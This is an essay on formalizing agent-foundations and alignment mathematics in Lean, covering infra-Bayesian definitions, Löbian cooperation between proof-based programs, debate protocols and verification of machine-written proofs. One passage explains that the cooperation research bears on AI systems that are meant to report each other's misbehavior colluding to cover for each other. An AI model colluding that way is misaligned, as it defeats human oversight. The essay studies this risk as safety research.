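Infra-Bayesianism has had several basic objects since 2020, and researchers still use more than one of them, whereas the central definition of logical induction has stayed the same since 2016. This makes infra-Bayesianism a good test of the common worry that a definition formalized early in Lean will stay in use after theorists have found a better one. It appears to have no public Lean formalization, but the changes to its definitions on paper show what a library would have had to accommodate.

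### Valuing bets by the worst case

Suppose all you know about a coin is that its chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6. A Bayesian would settle on a single probability, perhaps by averaging over the range. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the whole range, which is a simple credal set, and values a bet by its lowest expected payoff across the range. A bet that pays $1 on heads is worth 30 cents, so the agent would rather have a sure 35 cents. A bet that pays $1 on tails is worth 40 cents, because the chance of tails is at least 0.4.

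In general, the value of a payoff f under a credal set C is the smallest expected payoff that any distribution μ in C gives it:

E_C[f] = min over μ in C of E_μ[f].

The agent works this out for every policy (a full plan of what to do after each possible history) and picks the one with the highest value.

These values don't add up the way ordinary expectations do. Someone who holds both bets gets $1 however the coin lands, so the pair is worth $1, although the bets' separate values total only 70 cents. Mathlib's integrals do add up, and many theorems rely on this property, so an infra-Bayesian library would need its own basic facts about worst-case values.

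The library's definitions would also have to specify whether the coin's chance of heads can depend on the agent's bet, which the coin example leaves open. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin of its own to decide whether to bet on heads or on tails. If the original coin's chance of heads is the same for both bets, the agent wins exactly half the time, and the plan is worth 50 cents. But Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, attach a separate credal set to each action, and the environment can pick a different distribution from each. The chance of heads could then be 0.3 when the agent bets on heads and 0.6 when it bets on tails, so the plan is worth only 35 cents. Lean would accept either reading, although the first suits an ordinary coin and the second suits an opponent who reacts to the bet.

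### Why the original theory used more than credal sets

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in a series of posts in 2020. They went beyond credal sets because an agent that uses credal sets can abandon a good plan when it learns something new.

For example, suppose a bag holds one red ball and two others, each of which is either blue or yellow. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, you win $3. Otherwise, you learn only that it isn't yellow, then bet on red or blue and win $3 if you are right. The table gives your average winnings.

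| Blue balls in the bag | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on blue | Bet on red, after hearing "not yellow" | Bet on blue, after hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3 | $2 | $3 | $0 |
| 1 | $2 | $2 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | $1 | $2 |
| Worst case | $1 | $2 | $1 | $0 |

Before the draw, the best plan is to bet on blue, which is worth $2 whatever is in the bag. Suppose the agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution by the ordinary rule for conditional probability. The worst case is now $0 for betting on blue and $1 for betting on red, so the agent switches to red. But it had already allowed for this news when it made the plan, so it has no reason to switch.

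Kosoy and Appel solve this by having the agent remember the winnings from outcomes that can no longer happen. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) write each element of a belief as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale and b is an offset. The pair gives a payoff f the value λE_μ[f] + b. If the bag has one blue ball, the yellow ball adds a third of $3, or $1, to the offset, and red and blue each keep their original weight of one third. Betting on blue is then worth $1 + $1 = $2, as in the plan. The other rows work out the same way, so the agent stays with blue.

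An infradistribution is a set of these pairs that meets several conditions, such as being closed and convex. A credal set is the special case in which every pair that matters has λ = 1 and b = 0.

The conditions changed during the original series. At first the theory covered only payoffs between 0 and 1 on compact spaces, and its sets included signed measures, which can give some outcomes negative weight. A later post allowed any bounded payoff and larger spaces, such as the real line, and dropped the signed measures. Appel had spent a month trying to make several useful operations work in the old version. The two researchers also changed their minds about three times on which extra points to include in an infradistribution, and they had to prove one of their main theorems again. A Lean library based on the first version would have needed a major rewrite while the series was still coming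 out.

### The versions since 2020

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) studies agents that are part of the universe they are trying to understand. Such an agent's hypotheses cover both the physical state of the world and the results of computations, and a construction called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe is running. The basic object is now an ultracontribution, a closed convex set of measures, each with total weight at most 1. If a measure is in the set, so are all smaller measures. The theory now uses losses instead of payoffs, so the worst case is a maximum.

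You can turn a credal set into an ultracontribution by adding all the smaller measures, which can't raise the maximum loss. You can recover the credal set by keeping only the measures with total weight 1. But some ultracontributions don't correspond to any credal set. For example, the one that contains only the zero measure represents a contradiction.

In a note written a year after *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy considered the post largely up to date and had found no new problems with it. The strongest objection was already known: the post's monotonicity principle seems to conflict with human preferences. Roughly, the principle prevents an agent from preferring that a computation not run, but people would surely want to prevent a computation that amounts to suffering. So a definition can be stable and still face a serious objection, and proof checking can't answer this one.

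The 2025 introductory sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* goes back to credal sets "for mathematical simplicity". Only its fifth part introduces more general objects, which it uses for Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles in which someone has predicted what the agent will do.

Two papers from 2025 also use simpler objects than the original series. Appel and Kosoy's paper on decision-making uses credal sets to bound an agent's regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of what the action with the best worst case would guarantee. In one standard setting, the bound over T episodes grows like the square root of T, while an earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Ignoring other factors, a million episodes would give 1,000 under the new bound and 10,000 under the earlier one. The algorithm that achieves the new bound is too slow to use in practice.

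The other paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), leaves out probabilities altogether. It considers learners that predict a set of possible labels, such as the emojis that might follow a message. A prediction is correct if it includes the emoji that the user picks and no emoji that the true rule forbids. Depending on the class of possible rules, the best learner's mistakes over N rounds either stay below a fixed number, grow roughly like √N, or grow in proportion to N. Kosoy notes that sets of probability distributions would be more general, but uses sets of labels for simplicity.

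Aryal and colleagues returned to infradistributions in 2026 to build what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. Their program handles finitely many outcomes and stores only the corner points of each set.

In most of these changes, researchers chose a more or less general object to suit the problem rather than correcting a mistake. A Lean definition of credal sets written in 2020 would still match the 2025 decision-making paper, whereas a definition of the most general object would have needed replacing almost immediately.

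### Which theorems would survive

One theorem from the original series would still hold after every change in how the theory represents a hypothesis. It says that if any agent can learn a list of hypotheses, then so can an agent that does as well as possible on average under a prior that gives every hypothesis some weight. An agent learns the list if its regret on each hypothesis shrinks to zero as it gives more weight to the distant future. Its regret on a hypothesis is its extra worst-case loss compared with the best policy for that hypothesis. The proof has three steps.

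1. Take an agent that learns the list. Finitely many hypotheses hold nearly all of the prior's weight, and the agent's regret on each of them eventually becomes tiny. The other hypotheses have little weight, and regret is never more than 1, so they add little. The agent's average regret therefore shrinks to zero.
2. The optimal agent does at least as well on average, so its average regret also shrinks to zero.
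3. If its regret on some hypothesis did not shrink to zero, that hypothesis would keep the average above zero, because it has positive weight in the prior.

The argument relies on regret lying between 0 and 1, but it works whether a hypothesis is a single distribution, a credal set or an infradistribution. Proving that an optimal policy exists takes a separate argument, which does depend on such details.

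Other results don't carry over as easily. Doubling every payoff doubles the value under a credal set, but it may not under an infradistribution, because the offset stays the same. In the bag example, if you raise the prize for blue to $6 after hearing "not yellow", the bet is still worth only $2, because there may be no blue balls.

Kosoy and Appel had to prove again the theorem that an infradistribution and its worst-case values determine each other. The version for credal sets is easier. In the coin example, the heads bet is worth 30 cents, so the chance of heads is at least 0.3. The tails bet is worth 40 cents, so the chance of heads is at most 0.6. These two bounds recover the original range. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) states this fact for any credal set on finitely many outcomes.

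| Result | What it depends on | What happens when the basic object changes |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal agent learns whatever any agent can learn | Regret between 0 and 1, and a prior that gives every hypothesis some weight | The same proof works |
| Beliefs and worst-case values determine each other | Closed convex sets and the allowed payoffs | A similar theorem holds, with a new proof |
| Doubling all payoffs doubles the value | No offsets | True for credal sets, false for some infradistributions |
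| Updating doesn't overturn a good plan | Offsets | True for infradistributions, false for credal sets with ordinary updating |
| The 2025 regret bounds | Distances between probability distributions | Infradistributions would need a new notion of distance and new proofs |
| The mistake bounds for ambiguous predictions | Trees and finite sets of labels | Nothing, because they don't use credal sets |

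### The logic that nobody could complete

The worry about freezing definitions is more serious for parts of the theory that don't yet work. Kosoy proposed an infra-Bayesian logic, in which statements stand for ultracontributions. "A and B" stands for the intersection of the sets for A and B, and "A or B" stands for the smallest convex set that contains both. An agent could use the logic to describe hypotheses and give more weight to those with short descriptions.

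Kosoy's proposal required every operation to be continuous, so that a small change in the inputs can't make the result jump. Kosoy later noticed that "and" breaks this rule. Let A be the statement that a number is exactly 1/2 − 1/n, and B the statement that it is exactly 1/2 + 1/n. For every n, "A and B" is a contradiction. But as n grows, A and B both approach the statement that the number is exactly 1/2, and "and" applied to two copies of that statement does not give a contradiction.

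Researchers advised by Kosoy then looked for a category, meaning a collection of spaces and maps between them, in which all the operations would work. They tried allowing discontinuous maps, but then carrying a statement back through two maps in turn could give a different result from carrying it back through the combined map. Enlarging the sets made "and" continuous, but "and" could still move two beliefs further apart, and the maps were not supposed to increase distances. Allowing maps to double distances didn't help, because ten such maps in a row could multiply a distance by 1,024. None of the candidates worked, and the researchers could not tell whether the problem was technical or deeper.

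A simpler version of the logic works on finite sets and covers all the examples the group gave. A Lean file for finite sets would therefore still be useful, but a library that assumed the full logic would have depended on a structure that might not exist.

Formalizing could also have exposed the problem sooner, because Lean would have required a proof that "and" is continuous. The counterexample is simple enough that a current prover would probably find it.

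### The cost of changing code

An early definition could become hard to replace because of the code built on it. Terence Tao has remarked that most of a formal proof survives when someone changes a constant in the theorem. Changing a definition is more disruptive because it can change which objects the theorem is about. If someone replaces credal sets with infradistributions, many statements stop compiling and some become false.

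The move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 was a much larger change. In 2023, volunteers finished moving Mathlib's roughly one million lines. A program made a first translation, which the volunteers then repaired by hand. This shows that a community can rewrite a big library, but the mathematical definitions stayed essentially the same.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment is a closer comparison because its team changed its definition of Ext partway through. The team usually used only listed facts about an object in its proofs. This protects proofs when a definition changes, but machine-written Lean doesn't always do it.

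Machines can repair broken proofs, however, and infra-Bayesianism is small next to Fermat's Last Theorem, so updating its proofs shouldn't take long. Rereading the statements is harder to avoid, because a theorem can still compile after a definition changes but mean something different. If someone switched the coin example from an ordinary coin to one that reacts to the bet, a later theorem about "the value of the best plan" might need no edits even though the value had changed, and someone who understands the theory would have to notice the difference.

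### Habits, and too many theorems

Researchers might also keep using a definition because it is already in Lean. If an AI prover can answer questions about credal sets in an afternoon but can't yet work with infradistributions, a theorist with a deadline will probably ask about credal sets.

There is little direct evidence about this. The 2025 papers show that researchers already choose simpler objects for convenience, even without Lean. But Aryal and colleagues returned to infradistributions even though their paper cites an introduction based mainly on credal sets. This is only one project, but it suggests that researchers will use a less convenient definition when their problem calls for it.

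AI provers could make the habit worse by proving thousands of theorems about one version. Tau Ceti's standard, under which a definition is trusted more as theorems build on it, makes sense when people choose the theorems because they need them. But a prover can derive a thousand easy consequences from a bad definition, and these provide very little evidence about whether the definition was the right one.

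Asking provers for theorems that distinguish the versions would be more useful. For instance, a theorist could use the bag example to request either a proof that updating never overturns the best plan or a counterexample. A prover would find a counterexample for credal sets with ordinary updating and a proof for infradistributions. The theorist would learn more from these two results than from many theorems about credal sets alone.

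### Keeping definitions replaceable

The most useful precaution is to prove theorems from a short list of properties instead of from a particular definition. For finitely many outcomes, the list could start like this:

```
structure WorstCase (X : Type) where
  val : (X → ℝ) → ℝ
  mono : ∀ f g : X → ℝ, (∀ x, f x ≤ g x) → val f ≤ val g
  zero : val (fun _ => 0) = 0
  one : val (fun _ => 1) = 1
  concave : ∀ (f g : X → ℝ) (p : ℝ), 0 ≤ p → p ≤ 1 →
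    p * val f + (1 - p) * val g ≤ val (fun x => p * f x + (1 - p) * g x)
```

`val` assigns a value to each payoff. A better payoff can't have a lower value, a payoff of 0 is worth 0, and a payoff of 1 is worth 1. Under the last condition, a blend of two payoffs is worth at least the same blend of their values. Credal sets have all these properties, and so do infradistributions in their later form. A theorem that also needs the doubling property would have to list it as an assumption, so readers could see that it might not apply to infradistributions.

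The list is also a definition, though, and it could also be wrong. Ultracontributions don't fit it, because they use losses, which reverses the last condition, and because their total weight can be less than 1, so a loss of 1 may count for less than 1. A single list for all three objects would have to be weaker, so less would follow from it.

Mathlib's treatment of probability shows how a general definition can reduce repeated proofs. A Markov kernel gives a probability distribution for each possible input. For example, it might give good weather tomorrow a probability of 0.8 if today is good and 0.4 if today is bad. Two random quantities can be independent outright, or independent once you know a third. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes one definition of independence, based on kernels, that covers both cases. Each lemma needs only one full proof,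 and the versions for the two cases then take one line each.

Because of the general definition, Mathlib defines conditional independence only on certain well-behaved spaces, a restriction the usual definition doesn't need. Degenne accepted this because those spaces cover nearly all uses, and left open changing the definition later. Degenne also chose the narrowest definition that covered the two cases at hand, rather than the most general one possible. Infra-Bayesianism now has a few well-studied versions, so its theorists could do something similar, though they have had much less time to learn what they need.

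Mathlib could supply other parts too. In infra-Bayesianism, an environment gives probabilities for the next observation after each history, but the theory often needs a distribution over complete, infinite histories. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) formalizes a theorem that constructs such a distribution for Markov chains from the kernels that give the probabilities of each move.

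When no short list of properties fits every version, theorists can define the versions separately and prove how they are related. They could first prove that turning a credal set into an infradistribution leaves every worst-case value the same. Any result about all infradistributions would then apply to credal sets. They could also prove that a credal set with only one distribution gives ordinary expected values. Aryal and colleagues similarly checked that their program behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent when probabilities are the only thing it is uncertain about.

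Theorists can also mark a file as provisional and add a note explaining why. In the note, they could list alternative definitions and describe which theorem or counterexample would make them switch. This takes a few minutes, and it would warn people and AI agents not to treat the number of theorems in the file as a sign that the definition is settled.

A sensible first file for infra-Bayesianism would cover finitely many outcomes and treat credal sets and infradistributions as two examples that satisfy the same list of properties. It could include the learning theorem, the bag example and the conversion from one to the other. The infra-Bayesian logic could go in a separate, provisional file, limited to finite sets until someone finds a category that works.

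## What has already been machine-checked

Proof-based cooperation appears to have been formalized further in Lean than any other part of agent foundations. It concerns programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, counterlogicals caused trouble because each program had to work out what would happen if it did something it doesn't do. A proof-based program can often avoid this problem by trying to prove only what its opponent will actually do.

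### FairBot and Löb's theorem

The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code matches its own character for character and defects otherwise, even if the only difference is an extra space.

FairBot responds to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. It looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), assuming it could search proofs of any length. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about programs, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

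It is harder to see what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Critch describes the natural guess in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016): each program waits for a proof about the other, neither makes the first move, and both defect. This guess is wrong because of Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955:

> If Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.

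Every proof has a code number, so "P is provable" is a statement about numbers, namely that one of them is the code of a proof of P. Löb's theorem shows that even a reliable system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can prove P. For example, if Peano arithmetic could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

Now let P be "both FairBots cooperate". The argument, as Levine presents it, goes like this:

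1. Suppose Peano arithmetic has a proof of P.
2. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates too, and P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only facts about what the two programs do, so Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
5. That proof really exists, so both FairBots find it and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too. Peano arithmetic can also check the proof of L, so it can prove "L is provable". Together these give a proof of P, and the theorem's assumption then gives P. So if L is provable, then P. This is equivalent to L, so Peano arithmetic has proved L. It can check this proof too, which gives "L is provable", and P follows.

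The argument relies twice on the system checking one of its own proofs. This takes no extra work when proofs can be any length, but it was most of the work of formalizing the argument in Lean.

People connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had used proof assistants to study self-reference years earlier. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, one of FairBot's inventors, and Ramana Kumar used an older proof assistant, HOL4, to build a tool that infers P from "P is provable". Löb's theorem rules this out for a system that relies only on its own axioms, so they added an assumption about very large infinite sets. They were thinking of an AI system that replaces itself with a new version and must trust that version's proofs. Fallenstein also worked with Jason Gross and Jack Gallagher on a proof of Löb's theorem in another proof assistant, Agda.

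### FairBot with a budget

Critch's version of FairBot searches only proofs of at most k symbols, and two copies of it cooperate once k is large enough. Critch's proof relied on assumptions about how efficiently the proof system can check its own proofs.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced those assumptions with a specific system, S, and proved the properties they needed in Lean. S is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Critch had assumed that S could confirm a proof of a given length with another proof of proportional length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much weaker bound, in which the length of the second proof can grow like the 16th power of the length of the first. This is still enough, because S has to check only proofs that are very short compared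 with k.

That step took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and statements, and Claude agents wrote most of the Lean over about two months. They started from Foundation, the logic library by Saito and Noguchi. To trust the results, a reader has to check ten definitions in addition to Foundation itself.

The table shows what FairBot does against six opponents when k is large.

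| Opponent | Opponent's rule | FairBot | Opponent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | A short proof exists |
| DefectBot | Always defect | Defects | Defects | No false statement has a proof |
| FairBot | Cooperate if there is a proof that the other cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Löb's theorem |
| CupodBot | Defect only if there is a proof that the other defects | Defects | Cooperates | Symmetry |
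| DIMCID | Defect if there is a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect" | Defects | Defects | DIMCID always defects |
| CupodTrollBot | Defect only if there is a proof that the other is CupodBot | Unknown | Cooperates | Depends on an open question |

The CupodBot result solves, for S, a problem that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open in 2022. FairBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that FairBot defects. Swapping the symbols for cooperating and defecting everywhere turns each of these statements into the other, and a proof of one into an equally long proof of the other. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though FairBot had a proof that it cooperates, which is impossible because S proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.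 This means that for every k, both statements are true but neither has a proof of at most k symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues had to design S carefully to make this work. Its axiom for the two actions states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. They also couldn't refer to a program by an ordinary code number, because swapping the two symbols would leave the number unchanged, so the new statement would still be about the old program. Instead, they invented names that change when the symbols are swapped. The problem could still be considered open for less symmetrical systems.

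DIMCID shows that proof-based programs don't always escape counterlogicals. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "I cooperate" is false, and a false statement implies anything, including "you defect". DIMCID therefore finds a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect", and it defects. Since a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, Löb's theorem implies that it defects against everyone once k is large enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell had incorrectly listed it as cooperating with CooperateBot. Correcting this also settled their question about what FairBot and DIMCID do against each other.

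### The nine matches that remain open

Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs, which make 78 matches, counting each program's match against itself. They determined the results of 69 of these matches. In the other nine, a program may need a proof that some search fails.

CupodTrollBot cooperates with FairBot because its search for a proof that FairBot is CupodBot fails. To cooperate in return, FairBot must prove, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of at most k symbols fails, and nobody knows whether it can.

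There isn't always a short proof that a bounded proof search fails. Suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof in S, of at most k symbols, that it defects, and otherwise defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and S would have proved something false. So it defects. A proof that its search fails would also prove that it defects, so that proof must have more than k symbols, or the search would have found it.

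The nine matches are related to how many symbols S needs to prove that it has no contradiction of n symbols or fewer. Logicians know this number must grow at least as fast as some small power of n, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough.

This question also affects PrudentBot, one of the best-known results of 2014. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues designed it because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot even though it could safely defect. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Before cooperating, it also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. For an opponent like FairBot, that means proving that the opponent's proof search fails. When proof length is unlimited, PrudentBot can do this check in a stronger proof system. Duclaux and colleagues built a version that limits proofs to k symbols, but whether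 it cooperates with FairBot, or even with itself, depends on whether it can find such a proof within that limit.

### An automatic pipeline, and collusion

An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs and all 45 matches between them, with proofs written by people. The group then built an AI pipeline that turns ordinary-language descriptions of strategies into Lean theorems about match outcomes. In a test on the same 45 matches, whose outcomes were already known, the pipeline re-proved 40 by itself. According to Levine, the workshop paper's version of Critch's theorem used a proof system made up for the purpose. The November paper is more convincing because it uses Peano arithmetic.

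Duclaux and colleagues are interested in cooperation partly because it can be harmful. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misbehavior, mutual cooperation means that they cover for each other. In simulations with eight programs, the researchers varied how much each program could learn about its opponent. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that their opponent was suitable, every simulated population ended in defection with 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent removed, and in full cooperation with 48% removed. Lean checked the results of matches between programs but not the population simulation, which was ordinary code.

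Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* uses Lean to check a scheme for cooperation between AI agents that can't read each other's source code. Each agent acts through a wrapper that makes its commitments binding. This is closer to how companies run AI agents today than schemes that rely on reading source code, but someone has to make every agent use the wrapper.

### What a prover would need to know about MAIS-01

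One version of MAIS-01, Levine's question about how much longer a proof of P can be than the proof of "if P is provable, then P", could look like this in Lean:

```
theorem lob_cost : ∃ c d : ℕ, ∀ (P : Sentence) (k : ℕ),
    ProvesWithin k (imp (Box P) P) →
    ProvesWithin (c * k ^ d) P := sorry
```

`ProvesWithin k` means that a statement has a proof of at most k symbols, `Box P` means "P is provable", and `imp` means "if … then". The theorem states that the proof of P is longer by at most a polynomial. Small details in the definitions of `Sentence`, `ProvesWithin` and `Box` matter.

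One such detail is the notation S uses for numbers. The statement "two FairBots with budget k cooperate" has to include k. A budget of one million takes 20 digits in binary, but in tally marks it would take a million, making the statement alone longer than the budget. In Duclaux and colleagues' system a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, so with tally marks neither FairBot could find a proof. Both would defect whatever the budget, which would reverse the main result.

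The order of the quantifiers matters too. The Lean statement puts c and d before k, so the same two numbers must work for every k. Writing `∀ k, ∃ c d` instead would make the theorem nearly worthless, because some bound always exists for any one k. There are only finitely many essentially different statements P for that k, and Löb's theorem gives a proof of each.

The answer to the correct version of the question is probably yes for Duclaux and colleagues' system, because they already have a polynomial bound for checking proofs, which is the resource-intensive part of Löb's argument. A better question may be what the values of c and d are. Levine would like explicit values, which would show how large a budget the argument needs.

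Levine also asks for a specific budget above which two FairBots cooperate. The Lean proof doesn't give one, because at some points Duclaux and colleagues use a theorem of Gödel's that guarantees a proof exists but doesn't limit its length. They therefore know that FairBots cooperate once the budget k is large enough, but not whether that means a thousand symbols or a number too large to write down. As a first step, which wouldn't require Lean, Levine suggests programming the search in a weak proof system for two particular programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

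### A debate protocol

Google DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* formalizes the main theorem of a 2023 paper by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras. In the original theory of debate, two AI systems with unlimited computing power argued about deterministic computations. The newer theorem limits the debaters' computing power and allows random computations that consult an oracle, which can stand for human judgments.

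The theorem requires that, for some number K, changing the oracle's probabilities by at most 1 percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most K points. If the debater on the correct side plays honestly, the judge then reaches the right verdict with probability at least 3/5, whatever the other debater does. Irving explained that the exact figure doesn't matter as long as it exceeds 1/2. A majority vote over 101 separate debates, for example, would raise the probability from 60% to about 98%.

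The formalization has seven main files. It proves that the protocol is correct and counts how often each player queries the oracle, but it leaves out memory and other computing time. Its result is slightly stronger than the paper's theorem, because the limit on errors has to hold only for changes to the oracle that the debate uses, not between every possible pair of oracles.

Irving wrote the formalization partly to learn how Lean 4 differs from Lean 3. No one appears to have built on it. The student who wanted a question bank about debate couldn't use it as a general language for asking questions, because it covers only one protocol.

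### Utility theory with an axiom that is too strong

Li (2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem in *From Axioms to Algorithms* and offers it as a foundation for work on alignment. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximizing the average value of some utility function. Alignment researchers often use this theorem to argue about what goals a capable AI system would have.

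However, the printed axioms contain a serious mistake. The usual continuity axiom requires that when someone prefers p to q and q to r, some gamble between p and r is better than q and another is worse. Li's version requires the same whenever p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is better than r, which allows q to be the same as p.

Suppose p and q are both a car and r is nothing. Li's axiom then requires some gamble with less than a 100% chance of the car to be strictly better than the car itself. But under the independence axiom, if the car is better than nothing, replacing part of your chance of the car with a chance of nothing makes you worse off. The axioms therefore contradict each other for anyone who prefers one lottery to another.

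As printed, the axioms describe only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries. The utility theorem holds trivially for these agents, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same value represents their preferences. Lean's kernel can accept every proof without anyone noticing the error. Requiring both of the first two preferences to be strict fixes it. A test lemma stating that some agent satisfies the axioms and prefers one lottery to another would have exposed the error.

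A theorem about an "aligned agent" defined using the same axioms would apply only to an agent that doesn't care what happens. Repairing continuity wouldn't be enough to prove anything about alignment. An AI system that wants to help people and one that wants to harm them can both have consistent preferences, so a proof would have to assume that an aligned agent has good goals. If the agent's definition requires its utility function to agree with people's, a proof that it prefers what people prefer only restates that assumption.

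### Aumann's agreement theorem

Robert Aumann's agreement theorem is about two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on.

Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree if those probabilities are not common knowledge. Suppose a number from 1 to 4 is drawn at random and the event is that it is 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is at most 2, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, Ann's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Ann knows Bob's probability because it would be the same if the number were 2. Bob knows Ann's because it is 1/2 whatever the number is. But Bob thinks the number might be 3, in which case Ann couldn't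 rule out 4 and so wouldn't know Bob's probability. Their probabilities are therefore not common knowledge.

Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains Lean proofs of this theorem and of a version that replaces knowledge with belief of at least a given probability p. The company's AI system, AxiomProver, worked on both, and people then cleaned up its proof of the original theorem. The company published the prover's input and output, so readers can see how much of the work people had done in advance. The accompanying paper's title describes the aim as "assumption accounting". This is a good use for Lean because the theorem depends on common knowledge, a condition that is easy to misread.

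### Rules for accepting machine-written learning theory

Alignment researchers who use learning theory can start from FormalSLT, a Lean library described in *From Agents to Axioms*. It has 412 theorems and lemmas in 20,080 lines across 45 files. Most concern how far a learner's performance on its training examples can differ from its performance on new ones. Some bound this difference in terms of how varied the learner's possible rules are, and others in terms of how much replacing one training example changes the learned rule.

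AI agents did the work in a run of almost 62 hours in May 2026, under rules that treated everything they wrote as untrusted:

1. Each agent got a specific theorem to work on and a separate copy of the library, so that it couldn't disturb the others' work.
2. It submitted its changes as a pull request, a proposal that the library can accept or reject.
3. The whole library had to compile with the changes, and the proofs had to pass checks for shortcuts.
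4. Lean's `#print axioms` command had to show that the selected theorems relied on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

The agents opened 67 pull requests, about one every 55 minutes. Of these, 60 were accepted into the library and seven were closed or replaced. The paper presents the procedure as its contribution and does not claim a new theorem in learning theory.

These rules protect well against missing proofs and hidden axioms. They wouldn't catch Li's mistake, because the faulty continuity condition is part of a definition, which `#print axioms` doesn't list. That may matter more in agent foundations than in learning theory, where the definitions are standard and many people could review them.

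### Verdicts in the AI Safety Formalization Atlas

Mario Brčić maintains the AI Safety Formalization Atlas. Its verdicts on submitted solutions to MAIS problems could be very useful, because AI systems can produce long solutions faster than Levine or anyone else can read them.

MAIS problems are written in ordinary mathematical language, so each verdict depends on how the problem is translated into Lean. For MAIS-01, a solution could pass even if the Lean statement had the quantifiers in the wrong order. It would help if the Atlas, like Formal Conjectures, published the Lean statement of each problem before anyone submitted a solution.

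### Has the groundwork led to new theorems?

Most of this work re-proves known results. The debate protocol, the utility theorem, Aumann's theorem and nearly everything in FormalSLT had already been worked out on paper. The clear exceptions are Duclaux and colleagues' results on programs and Mayer's answer to Kosoy's question about copying and interleaving.

Both exceptions relied on earlier formal work in general mathematics. Duclaux and colleagues used Foundation, and Mayer's agents used Mathlib. The projects that proved the new theorems also wrote the definitions specific to alignment theory. So far, no group seems to have proved something new using another group's formalization of part of alignment theory.

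It is also unclear whether the new theorems needed Lean. The argument about FairBot and CupodBot fits on a page or two of ordinary mathematics, and the one about DIMCID takes a paragraph. The important step for CupodBot was choosing an exact proof system, which someone could have done on paper in 2022. But anyone planning to write Lean has to make that choice, while Critch, Dennis and Russell could leave the system unspecified. Lean mattered more for the 96,000 lines about checking proofs, because few people would have wanted to read such an argument and a published proof of Critch's theorem had already contained a gap.

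The record is also very short. Apart from the debate protocol and Li's paper, almost all of it dates from 2026, and other researchers have had only weeks to use the November results. The nine open matches would be a good test because anyone can download their precise Lean statements, and they depend on a question that logicians outside alignment also care about. If another group settles even one of them using Duclaux and colleagues' files, that would be much better evidence for doing the groundwork early than re-proving another known theorem.

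## Whether a checked theorem says what its author meant

Settling one of the nine open matches in the files of Duclaux and colleagues means proving a Lean statement. The proof answers the original question only if the statement means what its authors intended, which Lean's kernel can't check.

Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, give a very small example of the problem. An AI system is supposed to state that 3/2 = 1.5 but doesn't specify what kind of numbers it is using. Lean then assumes natural numbers, and dividing natural numbers drops the remainder, so the system can end up with this:

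```
example : 3 / 2 = 1 := by decide
```

Lean accepts a proof that `3 / 2 = 1` because it reads 3 and 2 as natural numbers by default, and natural-number division drops the remainder. With `(3 : ℚ) / 2`, Lean uses fractions, and the kernel rejects any proof that the answer is 1.
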